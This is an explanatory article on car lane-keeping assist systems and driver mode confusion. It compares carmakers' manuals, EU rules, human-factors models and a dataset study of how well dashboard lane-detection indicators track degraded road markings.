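# Lane-keeping assist and mode confusion: when drivers misjudge whether the system is steering

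## Lane-keeping systems and when they act

Lane-keeping assistance covers functions that help keep a car in its lane by steering or braking. Some act only when the car is about to leave the lane and others steer continuously, but all of them stop under certain conditions, such as when the camera behind the windshield can no longer find the lane lines. The driver stays responsible throughout. A driver who does not notice that the help has stopped, or who never learned what stops it, may keep relying on it, which researchers call mode confusion.

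Suppose a 2025 Honda has held the middle of its freeway lane for ten minutes, with the lane lines on the instrument panel lit green. The car then enters a stretch of roadwork where faint old markings run beside the new ones. The camera loses the lane, the steering help stops, and the green lines turn white. The car doesn't beep because someone turned that alert off in the settings months ago. The driver, who is watching the traffic, lets go of the wheel to open a bottle of water, and the car begins to drift.

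The scene is invented, but each step follows from Honda's owner's-manual entry, *Lane Keeping Assist System (LKAS)*. Honda also tells owners that the system does not work with their hands off the wheel, so this driver has ignored an instruction. If the driver had kept their hands on the wheel, the steering help would have resumed by itself once the markings improved, and the driver might never have known it had stopped.

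Human-factors researchers describe such a scene using terms they developed largely for aircraft cockpits. A *mode* is a state of the system that determines how it responds to a given situation or driver input. If the Honda drifts left, the system pushes it back toward the center when the lines are green but not when they are white. The driver's *mental model* is a working idea of how the system behaves, which the driver uses to predict what it will do next. *Mode awareness* means knowing which functions the car has, which are active now, and what that leaves to the driver. *Mode confusion* is a mistaken belief about which mode the system is in. A sound mental model does not guarantee mode awareness. The driver in the Honda may know that faint markings stop the steering and still miss the change from green to white, while a new owner may see the white lines and not know what they mean.

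### Warning, prevention and centering

*Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (PARTS, 2024) contains usable definitions of the functions. PARTS is a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

Lane departure warning alerts the driver when the car approaches or crosses a lane line. The driver does all the steering. Lane departure prevention adds a momentary steering correction at the line or the road edge; some versions brake individual wheels instead. Between corrections it does nothing, so in the middle of the lane a driver cannot feel whether it is on. Lane centering steers continuously to hold the car at or near the middle of the lane. If a driver lets go of the wheel on a gentle curve, a car with only lane departure prevention drifts toward the line before the system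 acts, while a car with active lane centering follows the curve, at least until its hands-off timer runs out.

Product names do not reliably distinguish lane departure prevention from lane centering. PARTS uses "lane keeping assistance" for lane departure prevention, while Honda sells lane centering as its Lane Keeping Assist System. Hyundai has a Lane Following Assist, which centers the car, and a separate Lane Keeping Assist. Each has a green light in Hyundai's 2025 manuals. According to *Lane Following Assist Operation*, green means that the car is helping to steer toward the center, but according to *Lane Keeping Assist operation*, it means that the system has detected lane markings or road edges. A driver who assumes that the Lane Keeping Assist light means the same as the Lane Following Assist light will expect steering that the car is not providing.

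The car industry grades driving automation on a scale from SAE International, an engineering society. The scale sorts functions by how long they act and how much they control. Warning and prevention are Level 0 because they help only momentarily and the driver does the driving. Lane centering alone is Level 1 because it provides sustained control of steering. Adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and a gap to the car ahead, is also Level 1. The two working together make Level 2, or partial automation, in which the car steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises constantly. The UN rule on such systems explicitly leaves responsibility for control with the driver.

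PARTS counted the functions in about 98 million US vehicles from nine carmakers:

| Function | SAE level | Model year 2015 | Model year 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane departure warning | 0 | 12.6% | 92.5% |
| Lane departure prevention | 0 | 1.4% | 86.3% |
| Lane centering | 1 | 0.8% | 53.9% |
| Adaptive cruise control | 1 | 4.7% | 68.2% |
| Partial automation | 2 | 0% | 33.8% |

The nine companies account for about 80% of the US market (Tesla is not among them), and the 2023 column covers only vehicles built by July 31 of that year. The carmakers decided which vehicles met each definition, and PARTS did not test performance. The figures therefore cover which systems cars have, not how well they work or whether drivers switch them on. Lane departure prevention went from rare to nearly standard in eight model years. About a fifth of 2023 vehicles had lane centering without a combined Level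 2 system; PARTS notes that some models offer centering as an independent feature. Whether "lane centering" is tied to cruise control therefore varies among new cars.

### What starts and stops the steering

A lane centering function can be in roughly five states. When it is off, it will not steer under any road conditions. In standby, it is on but not steering because some condition is unmet. When it is active, it steers. When the driver overrides it, the driver's input briefly takes precedence, and then assistance resumes. After cancellation, assistance stops until the driver engages it again. Carmakers' terms do not match these states. Toyota calls a drop into standby "temporary cancelation". Honda mostly calls it suspension, but also describes the system as "temporarily" canceled when it fails to detect lanes, and uses "canceled" for an overheated camera or a dirty windshield.

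Pressing the button does not always start the steering. In the Honda, it starts lane centering at once if the conditions already hold and otherwise puts the function into standby, and only the color of a light shows which has happened. Toyota's *LTA (Lane Tracing Assist)*, from the manual for the 2026 Toyota Tacoma pickup, adds the requirement that the car's adaptive cruise control be operating for the function to steer. According to Tesla's *Autosteer*, part of the current Model Y manual, one press of the right scroll button on the steering wheel engages steering and cruise control together.

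Honda gives a working range of about 45 to 90 mph, with suspension above roughly 94 mph. At low speed a different function, Traffic Jam Assist, can steer instead, but only if the driver has enabled both lane centering and adaptive cruise control, according to Honda's *Traffic Jam Assist*. A Honda driver who uses lane centering without adaptive cruise control therefore loses steering help when slowing into a queue. Tesla's range is 30 to 140 km/h, with lower speeds allowed when there is a vehicle ahead.

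Honda's system requires detectable lane markings on both sides, and Honda lists many ordinary conditions that can prevent detection, including low sun, tree shadows, tunnel entrances, wet roads, the crest of a hill, and a vehicle too close in front. Toyota, Hyundai and Tesla systems can sometimes steer by the vehicle ahead when the lines are missing. This keeps the assistance going for longer, but the car is then following another vehicle instead of the lane markings. Toyota warns that if the leading vehicle leaves the lane, the Tacoma may follow it out.

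In the Toyota and the Honda, using the turn signal suspends lane centering, because the driver evidently means to leave the lane. In a Tesla with Auto Lane Change, signaling while Autosteer is active makes the car steer itself into the next lane if it detects the driver's hands and a clear gap. With Autosteer off, signaling leaves the steering entirely to the driver.

Toyota lets the driver override the assistance by steering, and a large force on the wheel suspends it until its operating conditions are met again. Honda suspends it when the driver turns the wheel quickly. In a Tesla, even a slight rotational force cancels Autosteer altogether. Yet Tesla also checks for hands by asking the driver to apply "slight turning force" to the wheel. A driver who responds a little too firmly will cancel Autosteer instead of keeping it on, and Tesla gives no figure for the force that separates the two.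 By contrast, pressing a Tesla's accelerator overrides the set speed only while the pedal is held down, and the car will not brake for obstacles during that time.

Any press of the brake pedal cancels Autosteer in the Tesla, but in the Honda a sudden press only suspends lane centering, which then resumes automatically.

All four makes require the driver's hands on the wheel and stop assisting if the driver does not keep them there. Hyundai's system shows a message after several seconds, adds a warning sound, then announces that the function is deactivated and cancels it. Toyota's alerts the driver, suspends steering assistance, and restores it when the driver grips the wheel firmly. Hyundai warns that gloves or a very light grip can trigger the warning while the driver is holding the wheel, and that objects attached to the wheel can keep the warning from working properly. The manuals describe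 the delay before assistance ends as "several seconds" or "a certain amount of time," so they don't tell drivers exactly how long they can take their hands off the wheel before it stops.

Cars also differ in how they notify drivers of a change. Tesla sounds a chime whenever Autosteer cancels. Toyota's buzzer "may sound," and Honda's beep is optional. Hyundai mentions only a light, which blinks white and turns gray. A driver watching the road, as drivers are supposed to, can easily miss a change of color. Silent deactivation is when assistance stops with no signal, or with none that the driver notices. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) examines how far drivers can trust the light itself, because they cannot observe a system's perception directly and the dashboard is their main source of information about it.

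### Three manuals side by side

The table shows how lane centering works in a 2026 Toyota Tacoma, a 2025 Honda and a Tesla Model Y. The Tesla text comes from the English version of the current Model Y manual on Tesla's Chinese website.

| | Toyota | Honda | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to engage | Turn on the Lane Tracing Assist switch with adaptive cruise control operating | Press the LKAS button and keep near the center of the lane | Enable Autosteer once in the settings, then press the right scroll button |
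| Dashboard in standby | White indicator, gray steering icon, gray or white lane lines | White indicator; white lane lines if the camera detects them | Gray steering wheel icon when available; gray dot when temporarily unavailable |
| Dashboard when steering | Green | Green | Blue |
| What stops the steering | Turn signal, large steering force, sharp curve, strong braking or acceleration, lost lane, hands off | Quick steering, sudden braking, sharp curve, lost lines, failure to steer | Scroll button, brake pedal, slight steering force, excess speed, ignored hands-on reminders |
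| Does it resume unaided? | Yes, when the conditions hold again | Yes, when the conditions hold again | No, the driver must engage it again |
| Does cruise control end too? | Toyota lists no such effect; ending cruise control does end the steering | Honda lists no such effect; cruise control is a separate function | In effect yes: the car slows by regenerative braking |

The last row matters most for a driver who judges by feel. Adaptive cruise control needs a set speed and a reading of the gap to any vehicle in front, so worn paint does not affect it. Lane centering needs to detect the lane and the driver's hands. When the paint fades, the steering can therefore stop while the car keeps holding its speed and braking for traffic. The driver's feet are still idle, so much of the feel of Level 2 driving remains, and on a straight road the loss of steering may take some seconds to show.

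An older Tesla Model 3 manual said that cruise control stayed active when drivers ended Autosteer by steering, and that they should press the brake to turn cruise control off. One owner complained to NHTSA (2025) that this had changed, four days after moving from a 2021 Model Y to a 2026 one. Turning the wheel in the old car ended lane keeping but left cruise control running, while in the new car it ended both. The owner discovered this in heavy traffic on a six-lane interstate and considered it a safety problem. This is a single account, but it agrees with the older and current manuals. One sentence in the current manual still describes the old behavior, with drivers raising their set speed after they disengage Autosteer with the wheel.

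Both designs carry risk. If cruise control stays on when steering assistance ends, the car does not lose speed during a lane change in fast traffic, but it still appears to be driving itself. If both end together, the driver can more easily tell whether the car is helping, but it may slow down unexpectedly. The new Tesla surprised its owner because of four years of practice in the older one.

A similar trade-off explains why the Toyota and the Honda resume steering assistance on their own. Shadows, junctions and worn paint interrupt lane detection so often that pressing a button each time would be tiresome, and many drivers would presumably leave the system off. But automatic resumption means that drivers can't infer from their last action whether the car is helping to steer. A Tesla driver who remembers canceling Autosteer can be confident that it is still off, whereas a Honda driver can't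 rely on memory because the assistance may have stopped and started several times since the driver last touched the button.

The manual a driver has read can go out of date. Toyota warns that a software update may change how a car's functions operate, that using them without knowing the new methods could lead to a fatal accident, and that owners cannot go back to an earlier version. A newer car may also lack a function that an older one had. InsideEVs reported that Tesla removed Autosteer from the Standard trims of the Model 3 and Model Y but kept cruise control.

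### On again at every start

The driver chooses to engage the functions described so far, but lane departure prevention in the European Union works without the driver engaging it. New passenger cars and light commercial vehicles there must have an emergency lane-keeping system, which warns of lane departure and briefly steers or brakes to correct it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646* (2021) sets out the detailed requirements and has applied since July 6, 2022.

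Under these rules the whole function must come back on every time the driver starts the car, whatever the driver did on the previous trip. European Union law ties this to the "vehicle master control switch," the device that wakes the car's electronics after parking. Any way to turn the function off must take at least two deliberate actions, such as pressing and then holding a button, and a warning light must stay on while the function is off. Drivers may silence the warning sounds more easily, but silencing them must not disable the warning or the correction. Carmakers may let the function deactivate itself in some situations, such as when a trailer is attached, but it must come back on as soon as the situation ends.

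The function has to do fairly little. It must work at least between 70 and 130 km/h, and on a straight, flat, dry road it must stop a slowly drifting car from going more than 0.3 meters past a solid line. The European Commission requires only a warning at dashed lines and nothing where there are no markings. Drivers may legally cross dashed lines, current technology has trouble telling an intended crossing from a drift, and the Commission feared that needless corrections would lead people to switch off the whole system. The driver must always be able to override the steering with a force of at most 50 newtons, about the weight of a five-kilogram bag, and the steering support must not cut out suddenly when the driver does so.

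The Commission also requires warnings that discourage drivers from relying on the function to steer for them. Each correction must trigger a visual signal. If a second correction follows within three minutes and the driver has not steered, the car must sound a warning. At the third correction, the sound must last at least ten seconds longer than the previous one.

A single car can therefore have one lane-keeping function on by default and another off. Honda's 2026 manual shows the same split where no European requirement applies. It lists the Road Departure Mitigation System among the functions that work without being switched on, and lane centering among those that the driver must turn on. According to the 2025 manual, lane centering also turns off each time the engine stops. A driver may feel the default function steer the car back from the edge of the road, but still have to press a button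 before the car will steer around the next bend.

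## How a driver's picture of the system goes wrong

The idea of a mode error came from the study of absent-minded blunders and early computers. In *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), the psychologist Donald Norman sorted about 1,000 incidents in which people had done something they did not intend. He used the term *mode error* for cases where someone misjudges the situation and then does what would have been right if they had judged it correctly. Most of his examples came from text editors that had one mode for entering text and another for giving commands. In one experimental editor, a typist who tried to enter the word "edit" as text while in command mode would erase the whole manuscript and then disable the undo function. Norman noted that the meaning of buttons and displays on aircraft autopilots also depended on the mode.

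Norman also considered how people catch their own slips, which requires feedback that differs from what they expected. His later paper, *Design rules based on analyses of human error* (1983), turned the classification into advice for designers. *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules*, from the book *Designing with the Mind in Mind*, summarizes one of its lessons as making the state of the system clearly visible to users. In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), Norman argued that accidents in automated industries came from inadequate feedback, not from the amount of automation.

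A text editor changed mode only when its user typed something, but airliners of the early 1990s also changed mode by themselves, for instance on reaching a target altitude or to keep the aircraft within safe limits. Pilots could therefore go wrong without touching anything, by failing to step in. In *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, David Woods, Nadine Sarter and colleagues treat a mode error as a breakdown between person and machine. This requires both a user who loses track of the current mode and a system that responds differently to the same input in different modes.

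Woods and Sarter had seen such breakdowns among 20 airline pilots, whom they asked to abort a takeoff in a simulator. Thirteen did not understand how the autothrottle, which sets engine thrust automatically, was controlling the aircraft. Three more understood it but could not apply what they knew in the moment, and only four responded correctly. The sample was small and aborted takeoffs are rare, but drivers can fail in the same way as the three pilots who understood the system. A driver can pass a quiz on lane centering and still let go of the wheel at the wrong time.

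### Two diagrams that drift apart

Engineers can make this more exact by drawing the machine as a state diagram, with a circle for each state and an arrow for each event that moves the machine between states. The user's mental model becomes a second diagram, usually with fewer circles. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a method for comparing the two, and John Rushby, and later Jan Bredereke and Axel Lankenau, took similar approaches. Both diagrams start in matching states and go through the same events. If they end up in states that don't match, the user is confused about the mode.

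In a simplified example, a car with lane centering and adaptive cruise control has three states: steering and speed control, speed control only, and no assistance. When the camera loses the lane lines, the car stops steering but keeps controlling its speed, and it resumes steering when the lines reappear. Pressing the brake ends all assistance. The driver pictures only two states, "the car is driving and I supervise" and "I am driving," and correctly understands that pressing the brake switches from the first to the second. But the driver has never learned that faded paint stops the steering, so the driver's picture doesn't include that change.

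| Event | State of the car | Driver's belief | What the driver can notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver engages both functions | Steering and speed control | The car is driving | The car holds its lane and speed |
| Lane line fades | Speed control only | The car is driving | A change of color on the dashboard |
| Truck ahead slows down | Speed control only | The car is driving | The car brakes by itself, as expected |
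| Driver lets go of the wheel | Speed control only | The car is driving | Nothing for some seconds on a straight road |
| Car reaches the edge of the lane | Speed control only | Something is wrong | The car is leaving its lane |

The diagrams first differ at the second row, but the driver has no strong reason to suspect a mismatch until the fifth. In the third row, the car brakes for the truck as the driver's diagram predicts, which would reassure a driver who had begun to have doubts. If the lane markings become clearer before the car drifts, the diagrams match again, and the driver may conclude that the system handles faded lines well.

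A second driver understands the system, including the effect of faded paint, but misses the change of color and so doesn't notice that the mode has changed. Explaining the system would help the first driver, while the second needs a more noticeable signal.

Eom and Lee (2015), in *Human-Automation Interaction Design for Adaptive Cruise Control Systems of Ground Vehicles*, give a test that a designer can run on a table of states to check whether a display groups them safely. Machines usually have more internal states than they display, so the display groups several states into one mode. Two states can safely share a mode only if every action available to the user in one is also available in the other, and the same action leads from both to states that again share a mode. In their worked example, internal states C-1 and C-2 both appear to the user as mode C, but pressing "up" leads to mode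 B from C-1 and to mode A from C-2.

Ordinary cruise controls have a similar problem. Eom and Lee list six states for a typical adaptive cruise control, two of which are easy to confuse. In the armed state, the system is on but the driver has not yet pressed "set." In the canceled state, it has already been running, and the driver presses "resume" to return to the old speed. Some carmakers display both as a single standby mode, so drivers can't tell from the display whether pressing "resume" will restart the system or do nothing useful.

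The simplified car also fails the test if its display has one light for "assistance on." If the steering is active, a driver who lets go of the wheel stays in the lane, at least until the hands-off warning. If only speed control is on, the car drifts. Eom and Lee's two main repairs are to give each state its own indicator or to change the machine so that the troublesome state no longer exists. In their simulator trials, changing the machine was safer and more acceptable. For lane centering, that would mean ending cruise control whenever the steering ends, much as the newer Tesla does when the driver turns the wheel. But a driver used to the old arrangement may find the simpler machine more surprising, as the owner's complaint about that Tesla shows.

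Real systems have too many combinations to check by hand. In *A Framework for Analysing Driver Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Shaikh and Krishnan (2013) modeled the vehicle, the driver and the road in one program and ran a model checker on it. A model checker is software that searches every sequence of events up to a set length for one that breaks a safety rule. Their rule was a safe stopping distance for vehicles in a convoy with tired drivers. If the checker finds a violation, the modeled system is certainly unsafe. If it finds none, the modeled system has been shown to be safe only for sequences up to that length. The method does not show whether the modeled driver resembles a real one, and Shaikh and Krishnan treat the driver model as a record of their assumptions.

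Eom and Lee also note that designers can use a formal comparison to find a missing arrow or a badly grouped mode, but not an icon that is too small or a color that is ambiguous. To find those problems, they have to test the display with people.

### Five misjudgements

A driver may believe that the system is on when it is off, and so be under-prepared. Janssen, Boyle, Kun and colleagues (2019), in *A Hidden Markov Framework to Capture Human–Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles*, call this a *miss*, a term from signal detection theory. In the Tesla Model S they describe, pulling a lever once started adaptive cruise control, and pulling it twice quickly started steering as well. If the car registered only one pull, it held its speed but did not steer, while the driver sat back and waited for it to do so.

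*Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs*, by van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues (2025) at the Dutch research institute TNO, describes a similar imagined case that ends in a crash. A driver tries to turn on a hands-off system but presses the button next to the correct one, sees no feedback showing whether the system is on, and lets go of the wheel. The car drifts into the next lane and hits another vehicle. The crash depended on the driver letting go and another vehicle being alongside, as well as on the mistaken belief. A driver who makes the same mistake but keeps holding the wheel may never notice it.

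The opposite mistake is to believe that the system is off when it is on. Janssen and colleagues call this a *false alarm* and describe the driver as over-prepared. That description is mostly right for steering, because steering unnecessarily has little effect on the driver beyond an unexpected tug on the wheel. It is a poor description when cruise control is still on. The Model S, like the older Model 3, kept cruise control running when the driver turned the wheel, so a driver who meant to take over completely could believe that all assistance had ended. On an exit ramp, that driver might lift off the accelerator and expect the car to slow down, but it would hold its speed.

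Drivers can also be wrong about who is steering after an override. Steering around a pothole may only suspend the assistance in the Honda, but it cancels Autosteer in a current Tesla. A driver used to the Honda who rents the Tesla will expect the assistance to resume when it won't. A driver going from the Tesla to the Honda will assume the assistance is still off after it has resumed.

Drivers may also expect help that the system cannot give. *Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system* (Liu and Hiraoka, 2019) gives the example of a driver who thinks that lane-keeping assistance works on a road with unclear lane lines, perhaps without knowing that it relies on a camera to find them. This driver may be right that the system is switched on but wrong about what it can do. Owners of cars with only lane departure prevention make a similar mistake if they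 expect it to keep the car in the middle of the lane.

Finally, a driver may know which mode is active but not what they must still do themselves. For example, a driver sees the green steering light, correctly concludes that lane centering and adaptive cruise control are both active, and then reads a message because the car seems to be driving well. Van der Ploeg and colleagues count this as a cause of mode confusion, separate from misperceiving what the system is doing and from not knowing how it works. Their example is a driver who looks away from the road without realizing that the system cannot handle complicated merging traffic.

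Plum and Shi (2025) distinguish two types of awareness in *Raising Awareness for Confusion* that help to sort these mistakes. Type 1 awareness is knowing which modes the car has and what each one does. Type 2 awareness is knowing which mode is active now. The driver who pulled the lever once instead of twice lacked only Type 2 awareness, and a clear light could have corrected that. The same light would do little for the driver reading a message, who already understands what the light shows.

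### Belief as a probability

A state diagram shows which confusions are possible but not how often they happen. Janssen and colleagues therefore add probabilities to the diagram with a hidden Markov model, a standard statistical tool with two layers. The first layer is the car's mode, which changes from *i* to *j* with a probability *a*ᵢⱼ that depends only on the current mode. The second layer is the driver's belief. While the car is in mode *i*, the driver believes it is in mode *k* with probability *b*ᵢₖ. For each mode *i*, the *a* values add up to 1, and so do the *b* values.

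The chance of a particular confusion at a given moment is the chance that the system is in a certain mode multiplied by the chance that a driver in that mode holds the mistaken belief. To use invented figures, if cruise control is on and the steering is off for 10% of a trip, and drivers in that state believe one time in five that the car is steering, they will be mistaken in this way for 2% of the trip. The model is called "hidden" because an observer would see only the beliefs and would have to infer the mode from them. Drivers largely have to infer the mode too.

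The Tesla example shows why the model needs more modes than the car's designers would list. With the steering off and adaptive cruise control on, the car behaves the same way however it entered that state. But a driver who chose cruise control alone knows that they must steer. A driver whose second pull of the lever failed to register probably thinks that the car is steering, and one who turned the wheel to take over may think that everything is off. Since the model does not track how the car entered a state, Janssen and colleagues split this state into three, each with its own likely beliefs. They end up with at least six modes for a car that people would loosely call "Level 2," and only one of the six fits that description.

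The model can also describe how a drive unfolds over time. Suppose the driver pulls the lever twice just before a bend, but the second pull does not register. The driver notices that the car is not following the curve, stops believing that the system is steering, and pulls the lever twice again. On a straight road, the same error could last much longer because the driver would have nothing to notice.

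In 2019, Janssen and colleagues had no measured values for the framework's probabilities. They proposed that researchers estimate them by counting actions that don't fit the correct belief. By their formula, a system with *N* modes has up to 2(*N* + 1)² links between modes and between modes and beliefs, where the extra 1 stands for anything the analyst has overlooked. That is up to 32 links for three modes and 98 for six. Analysts have to cut most of them by judgment, so a confusion that nobody thought of is likely to be missing from the result.

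### Why silence tells drivers little

The *b* values describe how often drivers hold a given belief. Similar arithmetic can track how sure one driver is from minute to minute. The numbers in this example are assumed.

A driver is 90% sure that lane-keeping assistance is on, and then feels nothing from it for six minutes. If it is off, the driver is bound to feel nothing. If it is on and acts at random moments about twice an hour, the chance of six quiet minutes is *e* to the power of −0.2, or about 82%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines the two:

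(0.9 × 0.82) ÷ (0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.88

After six quiet minutes, the driver's estimate of the probability that the system is on has fallen only from 90% to 88%. If the driver would instead feel the steering about once a minute with the system on, the chance of six quiet minutes falls to *e* to the power of −6, or about 0.25%. The same formula then gives a probability of about 2% that the system is on, so the driver should be nearly certain that it is off.

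| If the system is on, the driver feels it | Belief after six quiet minutes | Quiet time until belief falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Twice an hour | 88% | About 66 minutes |
| Once a minute | 2% | A little over 2 minutes |

The upper row resembles lane departure prevention with a careful driver who seldom gets near the line. The better the driver steers, the less evidence they get. The lower row is closer to lane centering on a winding road. On a long straight road, with the driver's hands resting on the wheel, lane centering may be more like the upper row. The driver in the table of events was in roughly that situation when the paint faded.

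The calculation also overestimates real drivers, since it assumes that they keep track of what they have not felt, which people do poorly. In the cockpit simulator, the guidance signal for the descent failed during the final approach, and its indicator vanished from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at that display. Norman's condition for catching a slip is a difference between what people expect and what happens, and that condition is hard to meet when they expect nothing in particular.

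### How much the term should cover

Researchers disagree on how broadly to apply the term "mode confusion." In 2016 a driver using partial automation died when the car hit a truck crossing the highway. Janssen and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether mode confusion caused the driver's long distraction, but argue that ignoring the system's explicit limits "suggests a mode confusion." Liu and Hiraoka call the same crash a case of overtrust, noting that the driver had held the wheel for only 25 seconds in the 37 minutes before it. They define overtrust as trusting the system with a task it cannot handle, which a driver can do while knowing which mode the car is in.

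The term "mode confusion" has also been applied to drivers who are unsure. In *I don't know if I use it*, Mohammad, Calvert and Hagenzieker (2026) reanalyzed a survey of 838 drivers and linked that answer to mode confusion. But drivers who give that answer don't hold a false belief about the mode, and may be better off than drivers who are confidently wrong.

If every driver who looks away from the road counts as mode-confused, carmakers will try to solve the problem with brighter icons, which won't help drivers who understood the old ones. Plum and Shi describe a driver who replies to a text message from their spouse in a car that requires hands on the wheel. The driver may think the car is in a mode that allows this, or may know it isn't and decide that the message matters more, which researchers call misuse. A passenger would see the same behavior in both cases.

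Van der Ploeg and colleagues, who use the wider definition, note that the causes of mode confusion often interact. For example, a driver who doesn't know how the system works may also misread its signals. One argument for the wider definition is based on the driving levels. At Level 3 the car does all the driving under set conditions and the driver may look away, whereas at Level 2 the driver must keep watching. A driver who believes they may look away in a Level 2 car is mistaking one kind of mode for another, even if they can name the dashboard icon.

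That argument does not apply to the driver who knows the duty and texts anyway. One way to separate the cases is to imagine telling each driver which mode the car is in and what that mode requires of them. The confused driver would put the phone down. The driver who overrates the system might agree and keep typing, confident that nothing will happen. The driver who has knowingly accepted the risk would learn nothing new.

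Researchers cannot run that test on recorded drives, and behavior alone is a weak substitute. Plum and Shi point out that a driver with a wrong picture of the system may also act correctly, by luck or because the car's design nudges them into it. They recommend combining measures, such as observing what drivers do and asking what they believe. Using camera footage of hands off the wheel to identify confused drivers will wrongly include some who know exactly what the car is doing and miss confused drivers who hold the wheel out of habit.

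## What the dashboard reports and what the system sees

In the invented examples so far, drivers missed or misread a dashboard that was correct. Recordings from real cars show that reading the dashboard correctly is not always enough. A display can keep showing the lane lines as detected where a second camera can barely find them, and a car can leave its lane while its own camera detects the lines well.

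Carmakers seldom share records of failures, so researchers collect their own. *OpenLKA* (Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of 389.1 hours of driving in 62 car models. The researchers mounted an aftermarket device, the comma three-X, on the windshield. It has its own camera and reads the messages between the car's computers through the diagnostic port. Depending on the model, these messages can include whether lane centering is engaged, whether the car's camera has found the lane lines, and how hard the driver is turning the wheel. The device can steer a car by running openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, but here it only recorded. Openpilot's vision software still estimated where the lines were, so the recordings contain separate readings of the same road from the car and from openpilot.

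Three drivers collected 323 of the hours in 19 models of rental car around Tampa, Florida, where they sought out heavy rain, sharp curves and unclear markings. Device users around the world contributed the rest.

### Losing the lines and losing the lane

*Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares a random sample of normal driving with the stretches of OpenLKA in which a car strayed more than 0.25 meters from the center of its lane or its lane centering disengaged. On flat, nearly straight roads with clear markings, the cars stayed within 0.2 meters of center. Most of the problems occurred on sharp curves or where the lane markings were faded or barely stood out from the pavement. In *OpenLKA* itself, visibility problems account for more than 60% of the recorded disengagements.

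Some failures start with the camera. On a pale road with white lines, one car drifted 0.4 meters right and then 0.8 meters left, where a large truck was passing, and the driver had to take over. In other cases the camera finds the lines but the software plans a poor path between them. A Hyundai Ioniq 5 detected the lines clearly at a merge but moved 0.4 meters left and then disengaged. By contrast, a Ford Mustang Mach-E stayed centered where its road split, perhaps because its software follows whichever line does not change.

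A car can also fail to carry out a sound plan. An Ioniq 5 ran 1.2 meters wide on a sharp left-hand bend, far enough to cross the line in most lanes. Wang and colleagues suspect the limits that carmakers place on steering force for safety, and their formula shows why a car is more likely to reach those limits when it takes a bend at speed. A car at speed *v* on an unbanked curve of radius *R* needs a sideways acceleration of *v*²/*R*, and the steering torque has to rise in proportion. As the car enters the bend, the curvature 1/*R* grows with every meter, so the torque must build at a rate proportional to *v*³. Entering the same bend at 60 mph instead of 50 requires the torque to build about 73% faster, and the car runs wide if the system can't keep up.

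On a bend where the system detects the lane markings but doesn't steer enough to stay between them, the lines on the dashboard could correctly stay lit as the car leaves its lane. A driver who takes the lit lines to mean that the car will follow the curve has misunderstood the display, which shows only that the system has detected the markings. Better lane detection would not correct that misunderstanding.

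### Grading a display without an answer key

Yang and colleagues examined whether the display changes when the lines become hard to detect. They used the difficult part of the OpenLKA dataset, limited to car models whose lane-detection status they could decode from the network messages. After screening, they had 39,800 seconds (about 11 hours) of driving from 13 models: eight from Toyota and its Lexus brand, four from Hyundai, and one from Honda.

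A direct test would require a second-by-second record of whether the markings were good enough for a camera. Nobody has such a record, because the answer depends on wear, light, weather and the camera itself. Yang and colleagues therefore compared three imperfect signals: the car's own status (detected or not detected), whether openpilot's confidence in its lane reading was low (below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), and whether the driver turned the wheel hard within the next three seconds, which may mean that something needed correcting.

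Yang and colleagues combined the signals in a *latent-class model*, which medical statisticians use to judge diagnostic tests when no test is perfect. The model assumes that each second belongs to one of two hidden classes, degraded or not degraded, where degraded means that the markings are hard for a camera to detect. Each signal has a *sensitivity*, the share of degraded seconds in which it gives the alarm, and a *specificity*, the share of other seconds in which it does not.

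Three yes-or-no signals can combine in eight patterns. The shares of the eight patterns add up to 100%, so only seven of them are independent. That is just enough to estimate the model's seven unknowns, which are the share of seconds that are degraded and the sensitivity and specificity of each of the three signals. A computer searches for the seven values that best reproduce the observed shares.

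For example, consider the pattern in which the display shows "detected," openpilot's confidence is low, and the driver does not steer hard. In the final estimates, 13% of seconds are degraded. In those seconds the display misses the problem 53% of the time, openpilot catches it 80% of the time, and the driver makes no hard input 71% of the time. The corresponding figures for the other 87% of seconds are 84%, 1% and 94%. The model expects the pattern this often:

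(0.13 × 0.53 × 0.80 × 0.71) + (0.87 × 0.84 × 0.01 × 0.94) ≈ 0.039 + 0.007 = 0.046

The pattern should appear in about 4.6% of seconds, and about 85% of those seconds should be degraded. Multiplying the probabilities this way is valid only if the three signals go wrong independently.

### Half of the degraded seconds

Across all 13 models, the display showed "not detected" in only 47% of degraded seconds (95% confidence interval 34% to 62%). Yang and colleagues also looked at low-confidence episodes, in which openpilot's confidence stayed low for at least two seconds. They call a second *silent* if the display shows "detected" while that confidence is low. Unlike in silent deactivation, the steering may still be on during a silent second.

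| | All | Toyota and Lexus | Hyundai | Honda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 13 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Seconds of driving | 39,800 | 16,605 | 18,744 | 4,451 |
| Degraded seconds shown as "not detected" | 47% | 46% | 44% | 79% |
| Low-confidence episodes with no "not detected" at any point | about 50% | 50% | 54% | 10% |
| Agreement with openpilot (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
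| Silent seconds per hour of driving | 216 | 271 | 209 | 37 |

In about half of the episodes, the display never changed. When it did change, it usually did so within the first second, so drivers who had seen no change by then gained little by waiting.

The display also gave false alarms. In 1,000 seconds of this driving, about 130 would be degraded, and the display would show "not detected" in 61 of those and in about 139 of the other 870. Only 30% of "not detected" readings fell in degraded seconds, and a driver who often sees the lines vanish from the display on a well-marked road may stop paying attention to it. A "detected" reading was right 92% of the time, but a driver who ignored the display and always assumed good markings would have been right 87% of the time.

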